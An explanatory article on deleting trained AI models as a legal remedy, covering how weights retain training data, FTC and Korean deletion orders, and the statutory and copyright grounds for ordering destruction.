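# Deleting AI models as a remedy for harmful systems

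## What is a model, and what does it mean to delete one?

Model deletion means destroying a trained artificial-intelligence model, either because a regulator or court orders it or because the owner agrees to it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, first used this remedy in 2019. Until then, companies that broke data-protection law had to delete the data and perhaps pay a fine, but they kept whatever they had built with it. FTC officials called the new remedy "algorithmic disgorgement", after the older legal remedy that makes a wrongdoer give up unlawful profits. *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Goland, 2024) defines it as the ordered deletion of models or algorithms developed with improperly obtained data. Lawyers now also discuss deleting models because of the harm they do, regardless of the data used to train them.

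A model differs from what the word "delete" suggests, which is a file containing offending material that someone can find and erase. Much of the argument about the remedy depends on that difference.

### From job applications to weights

For example, an employer wants software to rank job applicants. It has 200,000 old applications and a record of whether a recruiter invited each applicant to interview. Together, these are the training data. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) explains that somebody must turn text or images into numbers before a computer can use them. Each application therefore becomes a list of numbers, such as years of experience and number of certificates.

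The model is a formula that converts such a list into a score. A very simple one would be

score = w₁ × (years of experience) + w₂ × (certificates)

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Training is the process of setting them. Suppose they start at 0.1 and 0.2, and the first record belongs to someone with five years' experience and one certificate whom the recruiter did invite, which counts as a 1. The formula gives 0.7, which is 0.3 too low. The training program now moves each weight by a small step size (say 0.01), times the error, times the input which that weight multiplies. So w₁ rises by 0.01 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.015, to 0.115, and w₂ rises by 0.003, to 0.203. The same applicant would now score 0.778. The program goes on to the next record, and runs through the whole pile many times, until the errors stop shrinking.

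Most modern models are neural networks, which stack many such sums in layers and feed the results of one layer into the next. They apply the same principle at a much larger scale. Lee and colleagues give the example of PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights. Training produces these weights, and it can be expensive. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, cites estimates of about $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can largely reproduce its abilities without paying for the training.

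During training, engineers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a crash or return to an earlier version. They seldom train a model from scratch. Our employer would more likely start with a general language model that another company has trained (a base model) and train it further on the job applications it has received, which is called fine-tuning. The hiring model's weights would then reflect both companies' data. Deleting the model means deleting every copy of its weights, including the checkpoints and backups.

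Lee and colleagues call a model by itself "an inert artifact". People use it through a system built around it. In the hiring case, the system reads the CVs, converts them to numbers, runs the model, applies a cut-off and shows the recruiter only a ranked list. Some faults are in the surrounding system and not in the model. For example, if the software rejects everyone who scores below 0.5, that cut-off is set in ordinary code, and a programmer can quickly change it without changing the model's weights.

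### Why deleting the data leaves the model unchanged

The scoring formula contains the weights and the new applicant's details, but none of the 200,000 old applications. If the employer erased all the old applications, the formula would still give new applicants exactly the same scores.

The legal scholar Tiffany Li, whom Wilf-Townsend quotes, calls what remains an "algorithmic shadow". An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) makes the same point about privacy laws that let people demand the erasure of their data, which also exist implicitly in any model that a company trained on them. Wilf-Townsend recounts that Google researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 distinct passages of its training data word for word, and some of the output included names and addresses.

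Even without repeating anyone's record, a model can do harm by drawing inferences about people's health or religion, for instance, including people who were never in the training data. Our hiring model affects next year's applicants, none of whom sent in one of the old applications.

If the employer deletes the data, it can no longer use that data to train its next model. Keeping the current model reduces this loss, though, because developers can use an existing model to help train a new one.

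### Why there is usually no single entry to remove

If the data have affected the weights, an obvious remedy is to find that effect and remove it. This would be easy in the two-weight formula. If the formula had a third weight, for gaps in employment, and that weight turned out to be unfairly negative, a developer could set it to zero and leave the rest of the formula unchanged.

Neural networks rarely have a single part that can be removed to delete one piece of knowledge. Knowledge does not typically sit in individual neurons, which *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes as a central finding of research into how networks compute. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) discusses the theory that a brain represents a concept by a combination of neurons, with each neuron taking part in many concepts. This is more plausible than the older idea of a "grandmother cell",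 a single neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. Even the famous "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. Researchers have observed something similar in artificial networks, where neurons also take part in many concepts.

The reason is partly limited capacity. Each layer of a network uses a fixed set of numbers, and a concept corresponds to a direction in the space those numbers define. If every concept's direction were at right angles to all the others, a layer of 1,000 numbers could hold only 1,000 concepts. Networks need to represent far more, so the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. This greatly increases capacity because the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the size of the layer.

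The drawback is interference, as a toy case shows. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, so its space is a flat plane, and it holds three concepts as arrows 120 degrees apart: an employment gap, night-shift work and a foreign degree. Erasing the direction for the employment gap flattens the plane onto the line at right angles to that direction. The arrows for night-shift work and a foreign degree become a little shorter and now point in opposite directions. For an applicant who has both, they cancel, so the erasure unintentionally leaves the layer registering neither.

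Large networks have more room than this and the damage is usually less stark, but the mechanism is the same. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) counts two people or things as superposed when the model's internal representations of them align beyond a set threshold in at least one layer. Any change to the weights that shifts one representation then shifts the other too. *AI Engram* (2026) describes this entanglement as the main obstacle to removing one concept without affecting others, because one block of weights supports many concepts and there is no obvious map from weights to particular memories. The paper still tries to find such a map, which is typical of a field where removal is a research problem rather than a routine operation.

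### Where the harm comes from

A complaint about the hiring model could have any of three causes, and they call for different remedies.

The employer may have had no right to the data. Suppose it copied the applications from a job board whose users never agreed to this. Improving the model's behavior would not resolve the complaint. Even if the model ranked people accurately and fairly, the employer would still have built something valuable out of data it should not have had.

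A model can also learn something bad from lawful data. If past recruiters passed over people with gaps in their employment, training on their decisions will adjust the model's weights so that it tends to do the same. The remedy then needs to change the behaviour those weights produce, rather than return stolen data.

A sound model can also be misused. A model that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs reasonably well is of little use for deciding which current staff to dismiss. If a manager uses it for that anyway, banning that use deals with the problem. Destroying the weights would too, but it would also end the model's harmless use in hiring.

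Margot Kaminski's 2025 review *AI Disgorgement or AI Recalls*, in the law journal Jotwell, describes a related distinction drawn by the legal scholar Christina Lee. Lee separates deletion that responds to unlawful training data from deletion that responds to harm in use, which works more like a product recall. She calls them "two distinct remedies that happen to share the same mechanics". Harm in use can come from a bad pattern in the weights or a bad decision by the employer, but only a bad pattern in the weights is a reason to change or delete them.

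### Four acts that are easy to confuse

People use "deleting the algorithm" loosely for several things an employer might do. The table sets out what each does to the hiring model.

| Act | Effect on the weights | What the employer still has |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying the weights | Every copy goes | The applications, unless it must delete those too |
| Retraining without some of the data | Training produces a new set | A working model, plus the old one until someone erases it |
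| Altering the weights to remove a behaviour | Some or all of the numbers change | Much the same model, without the behaviour if the method works |
| Taking the system out of service | None | Everything, on a disk, ready to restart |

Misunderstandings arise over the right-hand column. An employer that destroys its model's weights but keeps the applications can run the same training program again and get a very similar model, so an order against unlawful data normally has to cover both the data and the model. Retraining gives a clean result but costs as much as the original training, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to get the same result, called unlearning. Altering the weights leaves the unwanted behaviour intact in earlier checkpoints. Switching the system off stops the harm at once and is the easiest of the four options to reverse.

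Some measures fit none of these descriptions. A filter that catches certain outputs before the recruiter sees them changes the system but not the model. A limit on future training leaves existing models as they are, though Wilf-Townsend points out that commentators have mistaken one such limit for model deletion. In a 2023 case about children's voice recordings from Alexa, the FTC barred Amazon from using deleted recordings to build or improve models, but did not make the company destroy any model it already had.

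### Disgorgement, injunctions and consent orders

A person who violates someone else's legal rights ordinarily pays damages based on what the victim lost, whereas disgorgement is based on what the wrongdoer gained. The Supreme Court illustrated this in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), a unanimous ruling in a stock-fraud case, with a Virginia dispute from 1946. A coal company had the right to carry coal from one tract across a man's land by rail, but it also used the railway for coal from other tracts. The landowner admitted that this had done him no more damage than occasionally keeping him off the track while the extra carts passed. A jury still awarded him $500, and the appeal court upheld the sum as a fair value for what the company had gained by its trespass.

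So disgorgement can exceed the victim's loss, even where the victim lost nothing, but it is capped at the wrongdoer's net profit from the wrong. The aim is to remove the profit while avoiding a penalty as far as possible. In *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Sripetch* (2025), the Ninth Circuit decision that the Supreme Court affirmed, the agency had asked for about $4.1 million and the trial court had ordered about $2.25 million as net profits. In another of the Supreme Court's examples, a man ran a cave as a tourist attraction, and about a third of it lay under a neighbour's land. The neighbour, who had no way into the cave and had lost nothing, received a third of the profits.

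Model deletion looks like an unusual form of disgorgement compared with the cave example. Nobody works out how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data, and nobody receives anything, because the model is destroyed. For this reason, Wilf-Townsend thinks the comparison to disgorgement is loose and can mislead, and prefers the term "model deletion".

The remedy works more like an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A court that orders the employer in our example to stop using the hiring model, or to erase it, is issuing an injunction, and the employer risks punishment for contempt if it disobeys. Unlike damages and disgorgement, which address past harm and gains, an injunction governs future conduct.

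A consent order is equally binding, but the defendant agrees to its terms, usually to end a case without a trial. If the employer promises the FTC that it will destroy the model, and the agency or a court turns the promise into an order, the employer is legally bound to do so. A consent order issued by a court is often titled a "stipulated order", and several of the FTC's deletion orders are stipulated orders. Because the defendant agrees, no judge has to decide whether the agency could have imposed the same terms on a company that refused. When Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025, nobody had yet challenged the FTC's authority to order a model's deletion.

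## When have regulators had models deleted?

The FTC first ordered a company to delete models in 2019, and the company did not contest the order. Over the next five years the agency included similar terms in several privacy settlements, but since 2025 it has moved away from this remedy. South Korea's privacy regulator also ordered the destruction of a payment company's scoring model. In most of these cases, the public can read what the company had to destroy but cannot tell whether it did so, because the company sends its confirmation to the regulator.

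### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. In 2014 an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, gathered Facebook data for it through a personality quiz. About 270,000 people downloaded the app, according to MediaPost's *Cambridge Analytica Duped Facebook Users, FTC Finds*, but Facebook said Kogan also obtained information about up to 87 million of their friends. The FTC found that people who took the quiz had been falsely promised that the app would not collect their names or other identifying details.

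The quiz gave Kogan personality scores for people whose Facebook page "likes" he also had. He could use both to train a formula that predicted personality from likes alone, then run it on the quiz takers' friends, who had never taken the quiz. As with the hiring model, deleting only the records would have left the formula working.

Kogan and Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive, settled with the FTC in July 2019. The FTC announced that they had to destroy the personal information and "any related work product that originated from the data". Cambridge Analytica, which was in bankruptcy, did not oppose the FTC lawyers' motion for a decision without a trial, and the Commission granted it on 25 November 2019. The FTC's *Final Order* required the company to destroy the Facebook data and anything it had made even partly from that data, expressly including "any algorithms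 or equations".

The order took effect sixty days after the FTC served it. The company then had ten days to carry out the deletion and thirty to confirm it in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The order made an exception for material held by another government body, and named Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, as a possible holder. The ten days for that material would start only when the regulator returned it.

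The order did not identify a particular model, and there appears to be no public confirmation that anyone destroyed one. The consultancy was bankrupt and had no further use for its personality formula. The case mattered more for the order's wording, which Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* describes as the groundwork for the next order.

### Everalbum

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. According to the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law-and-technology publication, the company used its customers' photos to develop face recognition, which it sold to businesses under the name Ever AI and later Paravision. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had deceived users about this and had kept their photos after they deactivated their accounts. The company settled in January 2021, and the order became final that May.

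This time the FTC defined what had to be deleted. The order in its *Agreement Containing Consent Order* uses "Affected Work Product" to mean "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from users of the Ever app. Everalbum had ninety days to "delete or destroy any Affected Work Product" and swear that it had done so.

The company also had thirty days to erase the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts, and ninety days to erase the face embeddings of users who had not expressly agreed to them. A face embedding is a list of numbers computed from a photo of a face, and photos of the same person give similar lists.

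The clause on models was stricter than the clause on embeddings. The company could keep a user's embedding if that user consented within the ninety days, but it had to destroy any model trained on biometric information from Ever users, even if those users later consented. The definition set no minimum share of training data, so the company would have had to destroy a whole model even if Ever photos had made up only one per cent of the data.

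The order still allowed Everalbum to work on face recognition. Before training a new model on photos from users of its own consumer apps, it had to tell them separately from any privacy policy and get their express consent. This requirement did not apply to photos it obtained elsewhere. The company said at the time that it had closed the Ever app in August 2020 and released a new face-recognition model that September, trained without Ever users' data. So the model it had to delete was a commercial one, but by its own account it had replaced that model before it agreed to the order.

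Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the deletion of the models an "important course correction" from earlier settlements. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* reports only three publicly available submissions from the comment period before the order became final.

### The settlements of 2022 to 2024

The FTC then used the remedy against a wider range of businesses, and the things to be destroyed became more varied too.

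| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| WW and Kurbo (2022) | A weight-loss app took data from children as young as eight without proper parental consent | The children's data and any algorithms derived from them |
| Edmodo (2023) | A classroom platform collected pupils' data without valid consent and used them for advertising | Models and algorithms developed with data that neither parents nor schools had authorised |
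| Ring (2023) | A maker of home cameras let staff watch customers' private videos and trained algorithms on videos without consent | Certain older videos and face embeddings, and work products derived from the videos |
| X-Mode (2024) | A data broker sold phone locations that could reveal visits to clinics and places of worship | Past location data and products made from them, unless people consented or the company made the data anonymous or non-sensitive |
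| Avast (2024) | An antivirus company promised protection from tracking but sold browsing records through its subsidiary Jumpshot | The records passed to Jumpshot and any products or algorithms Jumpshot derived from them |
| Cerebral (2024) | A telehealth company passed patients' details to advertising platforms | Chiefly patient data not needed for treatment, payment or running the service, unless patients agreed to its retention |

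The WW case extended the remedy to children's privacy law, under which the government can also seek fines. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo paid $1.5 million. In the Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2022), the government and the companies asked the court to approve the terms, so the judge heard no argument against them. The public account of the case centred on parental consent and did not identify a trained model that Kurbo depended on. The deletion clause may therefore have been mainly a precaution, covering any algorithm the company might have built.

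Ring, which Amazon owns, is the clearest example in this group of a company that had trained algorithms on the disputed material. The FTC objected both to the training and to staff access to videos from people's bedrooms and bathrooms. The deletion clause was tied to a particular body of videos, so it didn't cover everything Ring had ever trained. Ring also agreed to pay $5.8 million for refunds.

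The X-Mode and Avast orders focus more on other products made from data than on AI models. X-Mode had sorted phone users into marketing groups according to the places they visited, including medical offices. A list of people who have been to a cardiologist can be as intrusive as a model, but a simple search of location records can produce it without any training. Avast's order named algorithms explicitly, but the business at issue was selling browsing records. These orders belong in the history because they prevent a company from keeping what it made from raw data after erasing the data itself, but counting every one as the destruction of an AI model would exaggerate how often that has happened.

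One further order from these years, against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023, concerned harm done by a face-recognition system in use.

### South Korea's order against Alipay

In the South Korean case, the model's purpose is known and it was used for a long time. Kakao Pay is a Korean payment service accepted in Apple's App Store. Apple had hired Alipay's Singapore company to connect payment services to the store and calculate a "non-sufficient funds" score for Kakao Pay's users, which estimated whether a customer had enough money to cover a set of purchases.

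To help Alipay build the scoring model, Kakao Pay sent it data on about 16 million users on three occasions between April and July 2018. The files included scrambled phone numbers and email addresses, account balances, and counts of each user's recent top-ups, payments and transfers. From June 2019 to May 2024, Kakao Pay sent data every day, eventually covering some 40 million people, and Alipay used the data to produce scores and update the model. None of these people had given proper consent. Only iPhone and iPad users could have needed a score, and they made up less than a fifth of the customers concerned, but Kakao Pay sent Android users' data as well.

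South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission decided the case on 22 January 2025. It fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million) and Apple 2.4 billion won. It did not fine Alipay, but ordered it to destroy the model to "address the root cause of violations" (PIPC, 2025).

In the Alipay case, unlike in the American settlements, the regulator imposed deletion as a sanction. There is also little doubt that a model existed to delete, since Alipay had been running it for almost five years. The regulator's announcement did not give a deadline or report that Alipay had complied.

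The Korean business newspaper Edaily reported that the Seoul Administrative Court ruled against Kakao Pay in June 2026, after the company sued to overturn its own penalty and corrective orders. The ruling supports the regulator's view that the data transfers were unlawful, which was also the basis for the order against Alipay. But the case was about Kakao Pay's sanctions, so it does not settle whether destroying the model was a proper response.

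### The FTC changes direction

President Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, directed the US FTC to review all its final orders and to seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025, the agency cancelled a 2024 order against a company called Rytr. This was its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant, and one of its features generated customer reviews. An FTC order barred the company from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials, but did not require it to delete a model. The FTC approved the order 3–2. Andrew Ferguson, one of the dissenters, had become chairman by the time the agency returned to the case and voted 2–0 to cancel the order. The FTC noted that Rytr had consented.

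Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the agency's consumer-protection bureau, explained the reasoning in March 2026 in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*. He said the original complaint did not allege that Rytr knew or had reason to know that any customer would use the tool to break the law. He also said it failed to show likely injury and ignored the tool's benefits, and he objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

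That argument is stronger against banning a product for what customers might do with it than against deleting a model built from misused data. Everalbum's alleged deception had already taken place when the company trained on the photos, regardless of what its business customers did with the finished model. The Rytr decision therefore does not weaken the reasoning behind the earlier deletion orders.

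Another part of the same speech could matter more for them. Mufarrige said privacy is often a "secondary characteristic" of a product, one that may not influence people's choices the way price does. Under US consumer law, a false statement is deceptive only if it is material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do. If the agency more often finds that broken privacy promises were not material, it will bring fewer of the kinds of cases in which it has asked for deletion.

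The Rytr decision also showed that the FTC can revisit an order fairly easily. The agency may cancel an order it considers contrary to the public interest, and it maintains that this requires no stronger showing than issuing the order did. The Everalbum order runs for at least twenty years, so a future commission could in principle lift its remaining duties, but it could not restore any weights the company had destroyed.

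### OkCupid and Clarifai

On 30 March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement in a case whose facts closely resembled Everalbum's, but the settlement contained no deletion clause. In 2014 the dating service OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos, along with location and other information, to Clarifai, which develops face recognition. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. According to the FTC, OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow this sharing, and OkCupid placed no contractual limits on how Clarifai could use the data. The agency also accused OkCupid and its affiliate Match of trying to conceal the transfer and obstruct the investigation.

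The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) names only two defendants, Match Group Americas and Humor Rainbow, which operates OkCupid. Some accounts of the settlement have treated Clarifai as bound by it too. The order also covers people acting in concert with the defendants, a standard phrase in injunctions, but the conduct it forbids is misrepresenting privacy practices when promoting or offering the dating service. It mentions deletion only because the companies may not mislead people about how far they delete data. It does not require anyone to delete photos or models, or to pay anything.

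Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted OkCupid users' photos and other data. On 16 April, Clarifai told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who had taken up the matter, that it had also erased every model it had built with this material and had not passed the material on to anyone else. Trahan called this "a step in the right direction" but said the FTC should never have settled for less. An FTC spokesperson dismissed the issue as baseless.

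Unusually, the public has the company's word that the models are gone, but that is weak assurance. The certificate that Reuters saw concerned the data, while Clarifai told a politician's office that it had deleted the models. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. Twelve years had passed since the transfer, long enough for the company to get most of the commercial value out of a model trained in 2014.

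The missing deletion clause could be read as a sign of new FTC policy, especially given a remark made the same day. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote Commissioner Mark Meador telling a privacy conference that deleting data and algorithms is among the remedies that "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He added that "all options are definitely on the table" and that a remedy must solve the problem. Hughes and Whitford also cite the agency's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy, which didn't require deletion either.

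The OkCupid and Disney settlements are not clear tests of whether the FTC still uses model deletion, because an order against either defendant would have missed the main holder of the data. Everalbum had both misled users and trained the models, but in OkCupid's case a different company had trained them, and the FTC did not accuse that company of wrongdoing. Disney allegedly mislabeled some of its YouTube videos, which led YouTube to collect data from children who watched them. Even so, no new FTC case is known to have ended in the destruction of a model since the change of administration in January 2025. Together with Meador's description, that suggests the agency now keeps the remedy in reserve, whereas it was a common settlement term under the previous chair, Lina Khan.

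### Why the record is hard to generalise from

The American orders show what companies were willing to accept or, in Cambridge Analytica's case, did not resist. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations and gave up its right to challenge the order in court. It had little reason to fight for a model it said it had replaced. Several other companies were in a similar position. Cambridge Analytica had collapsed, Edmodo had stopped operating in the United States, and Avast had closed Jumpshot four years before it settled.

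The models in these cases were also mostly small and built for one purpose, such as guessing personality traits, recognising faces or predicting a failed payment. Even when the company was large, as with Amazon's Ring, it had to delete only part of what it had built. A company can usually afford to retrain a small, single-purpose model on lawful data, or can do without it.

A general-purpose language model costs far more to train than the models regulators have had deleted, and many other products may depend on it. Its owner would have good reason to go to court before deleting it, and the FTC would then have to persuade a judge that it has the power to require deletion.

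## Who has the legal power to order deletion?

Wilf-Townsend found in 2025 that no American statute or regulation specifically addressed model deletion and that no court had ruled on it. If a company refused to delete its model, the FTC would have to defend the order under more general statutes. The agency can make a respectable case that it has the power, but its officials usually justify deletion by saying that wrongdoers should not profit, and a defendant would attack that reason first. American copyright law provides more clearly for destruction, but only some models fall under those provisions. In Europe, the data-protection authorities have jointly stated that a regulator may order the erasure of a model itself.

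### The FTC's own orders

The FTC can act without going to court first. Under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, it files a complaint before an administrative law judge, who holds a hearing and orders the company to "cease and desist" if its conduct is found unfair or misleading. The company can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal appeals court, which must accept the agency's findings of fact if evidence supports them. The FTC used this process for the Everalbum order, but without a hearing because the company consented.

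An order to stop a practice does not obviously require a company to destroy what it has already made through that practice. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, justified deletion by citing the agency's power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law", as the law firm Mintz (2024) quotes her. Goland gives the same legal basis.

Courts give the FTC a lot of room in choosing remedies. In *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946), the FTC had banned a company from using the name "Alpacuna" for its coats because the name suggested that they contained vicuña, a costly wool, when they contained none. The Supreme Court held that judges should overturn the agency's choice of remedy only if it has no reasonable relation to the unlawful practice. Even so, it sent the case back because the FTC had not properly considered whether a few explanatory words beside the name would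 protect buyers well enough. In *FTC v. Royal Milling* (1933), the Court had already treated trade names as valuable assets that the agency should not destroy if a milder remedy would work.

The owner of an expensive model would rely on both cases to ask the FTC why retraining without the disputed data, or paying for that data, would not be enough. The FTC would have a good answer in a case like Cambridge Analytica's, where the whole product was based on the Facebook data. Deletion would be harder to justify for a general-purpose model if the disputed records were a small fraction of its training data.

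The FTC's administrative orders also can't require a company to refund its customers, the Ninth Circuit held in *Heater v. FTC* (1974), because a refund repairs past harm and does not stop future violations. If a judge saw deletion as taking back the proceeds of an old deception, *Heater* would count against it. The FTC would have to persuade the judge that keeping the model in use prolongs the violation.

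### What the AMG Capital ruling took away

The agency's other route is to sue in federal court under section 13(b) of the same Act, which lets a court issue a "permanent injunction". From the late 1970s the FTC also relied on that phrase to recover money, and courts allowed it. In fiscal 2019, its court cases produced $723.2 million in refunds and surrendered profits.

The Supreme Court ended that in *AMG Capital Management v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). Scott Tucker's companies made payday loans online. A customer who borrowed $300 would expect to repay $390, but the fine print renewed the loan automatically, and the bill could reach $975. The trial court ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion. The justices unanimously held that section 13(b) did not authorise this, because injunctions address "ongoing or future harm" rather than repayment for past harm. They also said the FTC was in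 effect bypassing a separate process that Congress had created, with conditions, for getting money for consumers.

Wilf-Townsend argues that model deletion survives *AMG* because the defendant pays nothing and the order only governs its future conduct, by preventing it from using the model again. On this view, it helps the FTC that deletion only loosely resembles disgorgement, since *AMG* might otherwise have ended its use as a remedy. Wilf-Townsend adds that the FTC would face an easier test than a private plaintiff because it would not have to prove an injury that money could not repair, though a court would still weigh the interests on each side and the public interest.

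The argument is sound but limited, and it fits poorly with what the FTC has said about the remedy. Slaughter's premise was that companies "should not be able to profit" from illegally collected data or from algorithms built with it. Rohit Chopra said the Everalbum order made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception". Both describe a remedy for past conduct. A defendant would quote them and argue that destroying an expensive model is no different from taking the money it cost to train, which section 13(b) does not allow.

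The FTC would do better to argue that the harm is continuing, because a model may still reveal people's records or infer things about them that they never agreed to disclose. That argument is strong for a formula that guesses strangers' personalities, but weaker for a face-recognition model that would work the same if the company had trained it on properly licensed photos.

Section 13(b) also applies only to a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), a federal appeals court threw out a case against a drug company whose alleged misconduct had ended five years before the FTC sued. Suppose our employer had tricked people into handing over their job applications in 2023, stopped in 2024, and was still running the hiring model in 2026. Because the deception had ended, the FTC would have to show that running the model was itself unlawful,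 or that the employer was about to deceive people again. Section 5 also covers past violations, since it applies to a company that "has been or is using" an unlawful practice, but the FTC would then be relying on a cease-and-desist order, with the same doubts about *Heater*.

### The children's cases and the missing rule

Section 19 of the Act, which Congress added in 1975, provides a third legal basis. It lets a court grant whatever relief it "finds necessary to redress injury to consumers", including refunds and the return of property, but not punitive damages. The FTC can go straight to court if a company has broken one of the agency's formal rules, but for ordinary deception it must first win a cease-and-desist order.

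The rule on children's online privacy is one of these, and it was the basis of the WW and Edmodo cases. A judge in such a case could more easily treat deleting a model as redress, by analogy with returning the children's property. This is untested because both companies settled.

In 2022 the FTC considered strengthening its legal authority to order deletion. It asked for public comment on regulating commercial surveillance, including on a remedy that would stop companies from profiting from unlawful automated systems, but no rule followed. Supporters of the remedy have also wanted a stronger legal basis than the agency's general powers. *America's Next "Stop Model!"* (Hutson and Winters, 2022) argues for writing the remedy into legislation so that defendants would find it harder to challenge.

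Margot Kaminski, in Jotwell, suggests that Chopra and Slaughter may have been building a replacement for the money remedies that the FTC lost in *AMG*. The dates only partly fit, because the FTC had ordered deletion in Cambridge Analytica's case and reached its settlement with Everalbum before the Supreme Court decided *AMG* in April 2021. The loss of those remedies may still explain why the FTC used deletion so often afterwards.

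### Why the SEC's victory does not carry over

In *Sripetch*, the stock-fraud ruling of June 2026, the Supreme Court let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recover a fraudster's profits without proving that investors lost money. The ruling does not support the FTC, because it rests on securities statutes. One lets the SEC seek "any equitable relief" that benefits investors, and another, which Congress added in 2021, mentions disgorgement by name. The FTC Act has no such provision for section 13(b), so *AMG* still stands.

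The rule that victims need not have lost money helps in privacy cases, since most people whose photos train a model have lost none. But other parts of the case would hurt the FTC if it insisted on calling deletion disgorgement. Deletion skips the calculation of net profit that disgorgement requires, and the justices repeated the old principle that courts do not enforce penalties under equity, the branch of law that injunctions come from.

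Justice Clarence Thomas went further in a separate opinion, arguing that SEC disgorgement is now a legal remedy, not an equitable one, which would give defendants the right to a jury. Cadigan, Shah and Skey, in *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*, expect that question to reach the Court because the lower courts disagree on it. Thomas's argument concerns the SEC's statute, but the Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that a defendant facing civil penalties for securities fraud can demand a jury. A company ordered to delete a model that is its most valuable asset might well argue that the order is also a punishment and that it has the same right.

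The SEC and the FTC both began recovering wrongdoers' profits in the 1970s without a statute that clearly allowed it, and lower courts accepted the practice for decades. When the Supreme Court reviewed it, the SEC kept a narrower version of its power because Congress had given it broader statutory language, while the FTC lost its power. A few years of unchallenged consent orders are therefore weak evidence that the FTC can order a model's deletion.

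### Texas against Meta

State attorneys general enforce their own consumer and privacy laws, and they can also ask for deletion. Texas did so when it sued Meta in 2022 over the face-recognition feature that suggested names for people in Facebook photos. A Texas law on biometric identifiers requires companies to get consent before capturing a person's face geometry and to later destroy what they captured. Wilf-Townsend lists the case as one of the first in which a public enforcer other than the FTC sought model deletion.

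The biometric law provides for civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation but does not mention destroying models. To get an order for destruction, Texas would have had to rely on a court's general power to issue injunctions, including under the state's law on deceptive trade practices. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, payable over five years, so the court never had to decide the issue, and Texas did not obtain the destruction it had asked for.

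An enforcer that can obtain $1.4 billion has less need to seek deletion of a model. Texas could seek very large penalties, but the FTC often cannot, because it generally has no power to fine a company for a first deception.

### Copyright's power to destroy

Copyright owners, unlike the FTC, can rely on a statute that mentions destruction. Under section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act, a court that finds infringement may order the destruction of unlawful copies, as well as printing plates, moulds, film negatives and other "articles by means of which such copies" can be reproduced.

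When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023, it relied on this provision to ask the court to order the destruction of all GPT models, other language models and training sets that incorporate its work. Wilf-Townsend cites an early 2024 count by the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson, in which four of sixteen copyright complaints against makers of generative AI explicitly asked for the models' destruction.

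To use section 503(b) against a model, a plaintiff has to fit it into one of the two categories.

A model might be a copy under the Act, which defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, "either directly or with the aid of a machine". A disk holding a model's weights is a material object. If a short prompt makes the model produce an article word for word, then in some sense the article is on the disk, as a song is on a disk in a compressed file that nobody can read by eye. Wilf-Townsend cites A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, who argue that such regurgitation implies that parts of the training data persist in the weights. The usual reply is that a model stores patterns, and that AI developers treat memorised text as a fault to be reduced. This is a good answer for most of the training data, but not for the passages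 that the model can reproduce word for word.

The model might instead be an article for making copies, like a printing plate. A plaintiff would then have to show only that someone can use the model to reproduce the text, not where the text sits in the weights. But a language model is somewhere between a plate, which prints one book, and a photocopier, which can copy any book. Nobody would expect a court to destroy every photocopier. Unlike a photocopier, a model can produce the text without anyone supplying the original, but reproducing newspaper articles is a tiny part of its use.

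Either way, the argument depends on what the model can output. Our hiring model returns a single score, so nobody could use it to reproduce a job application. Even if the employer had infringed copyright in all 200,000 applications by copying them, section 503(b) would cover the copied files but would be hard to apply to the model. An FTC order against "affected work product" doesn't have this limit, because it applies to anything developed with the data.

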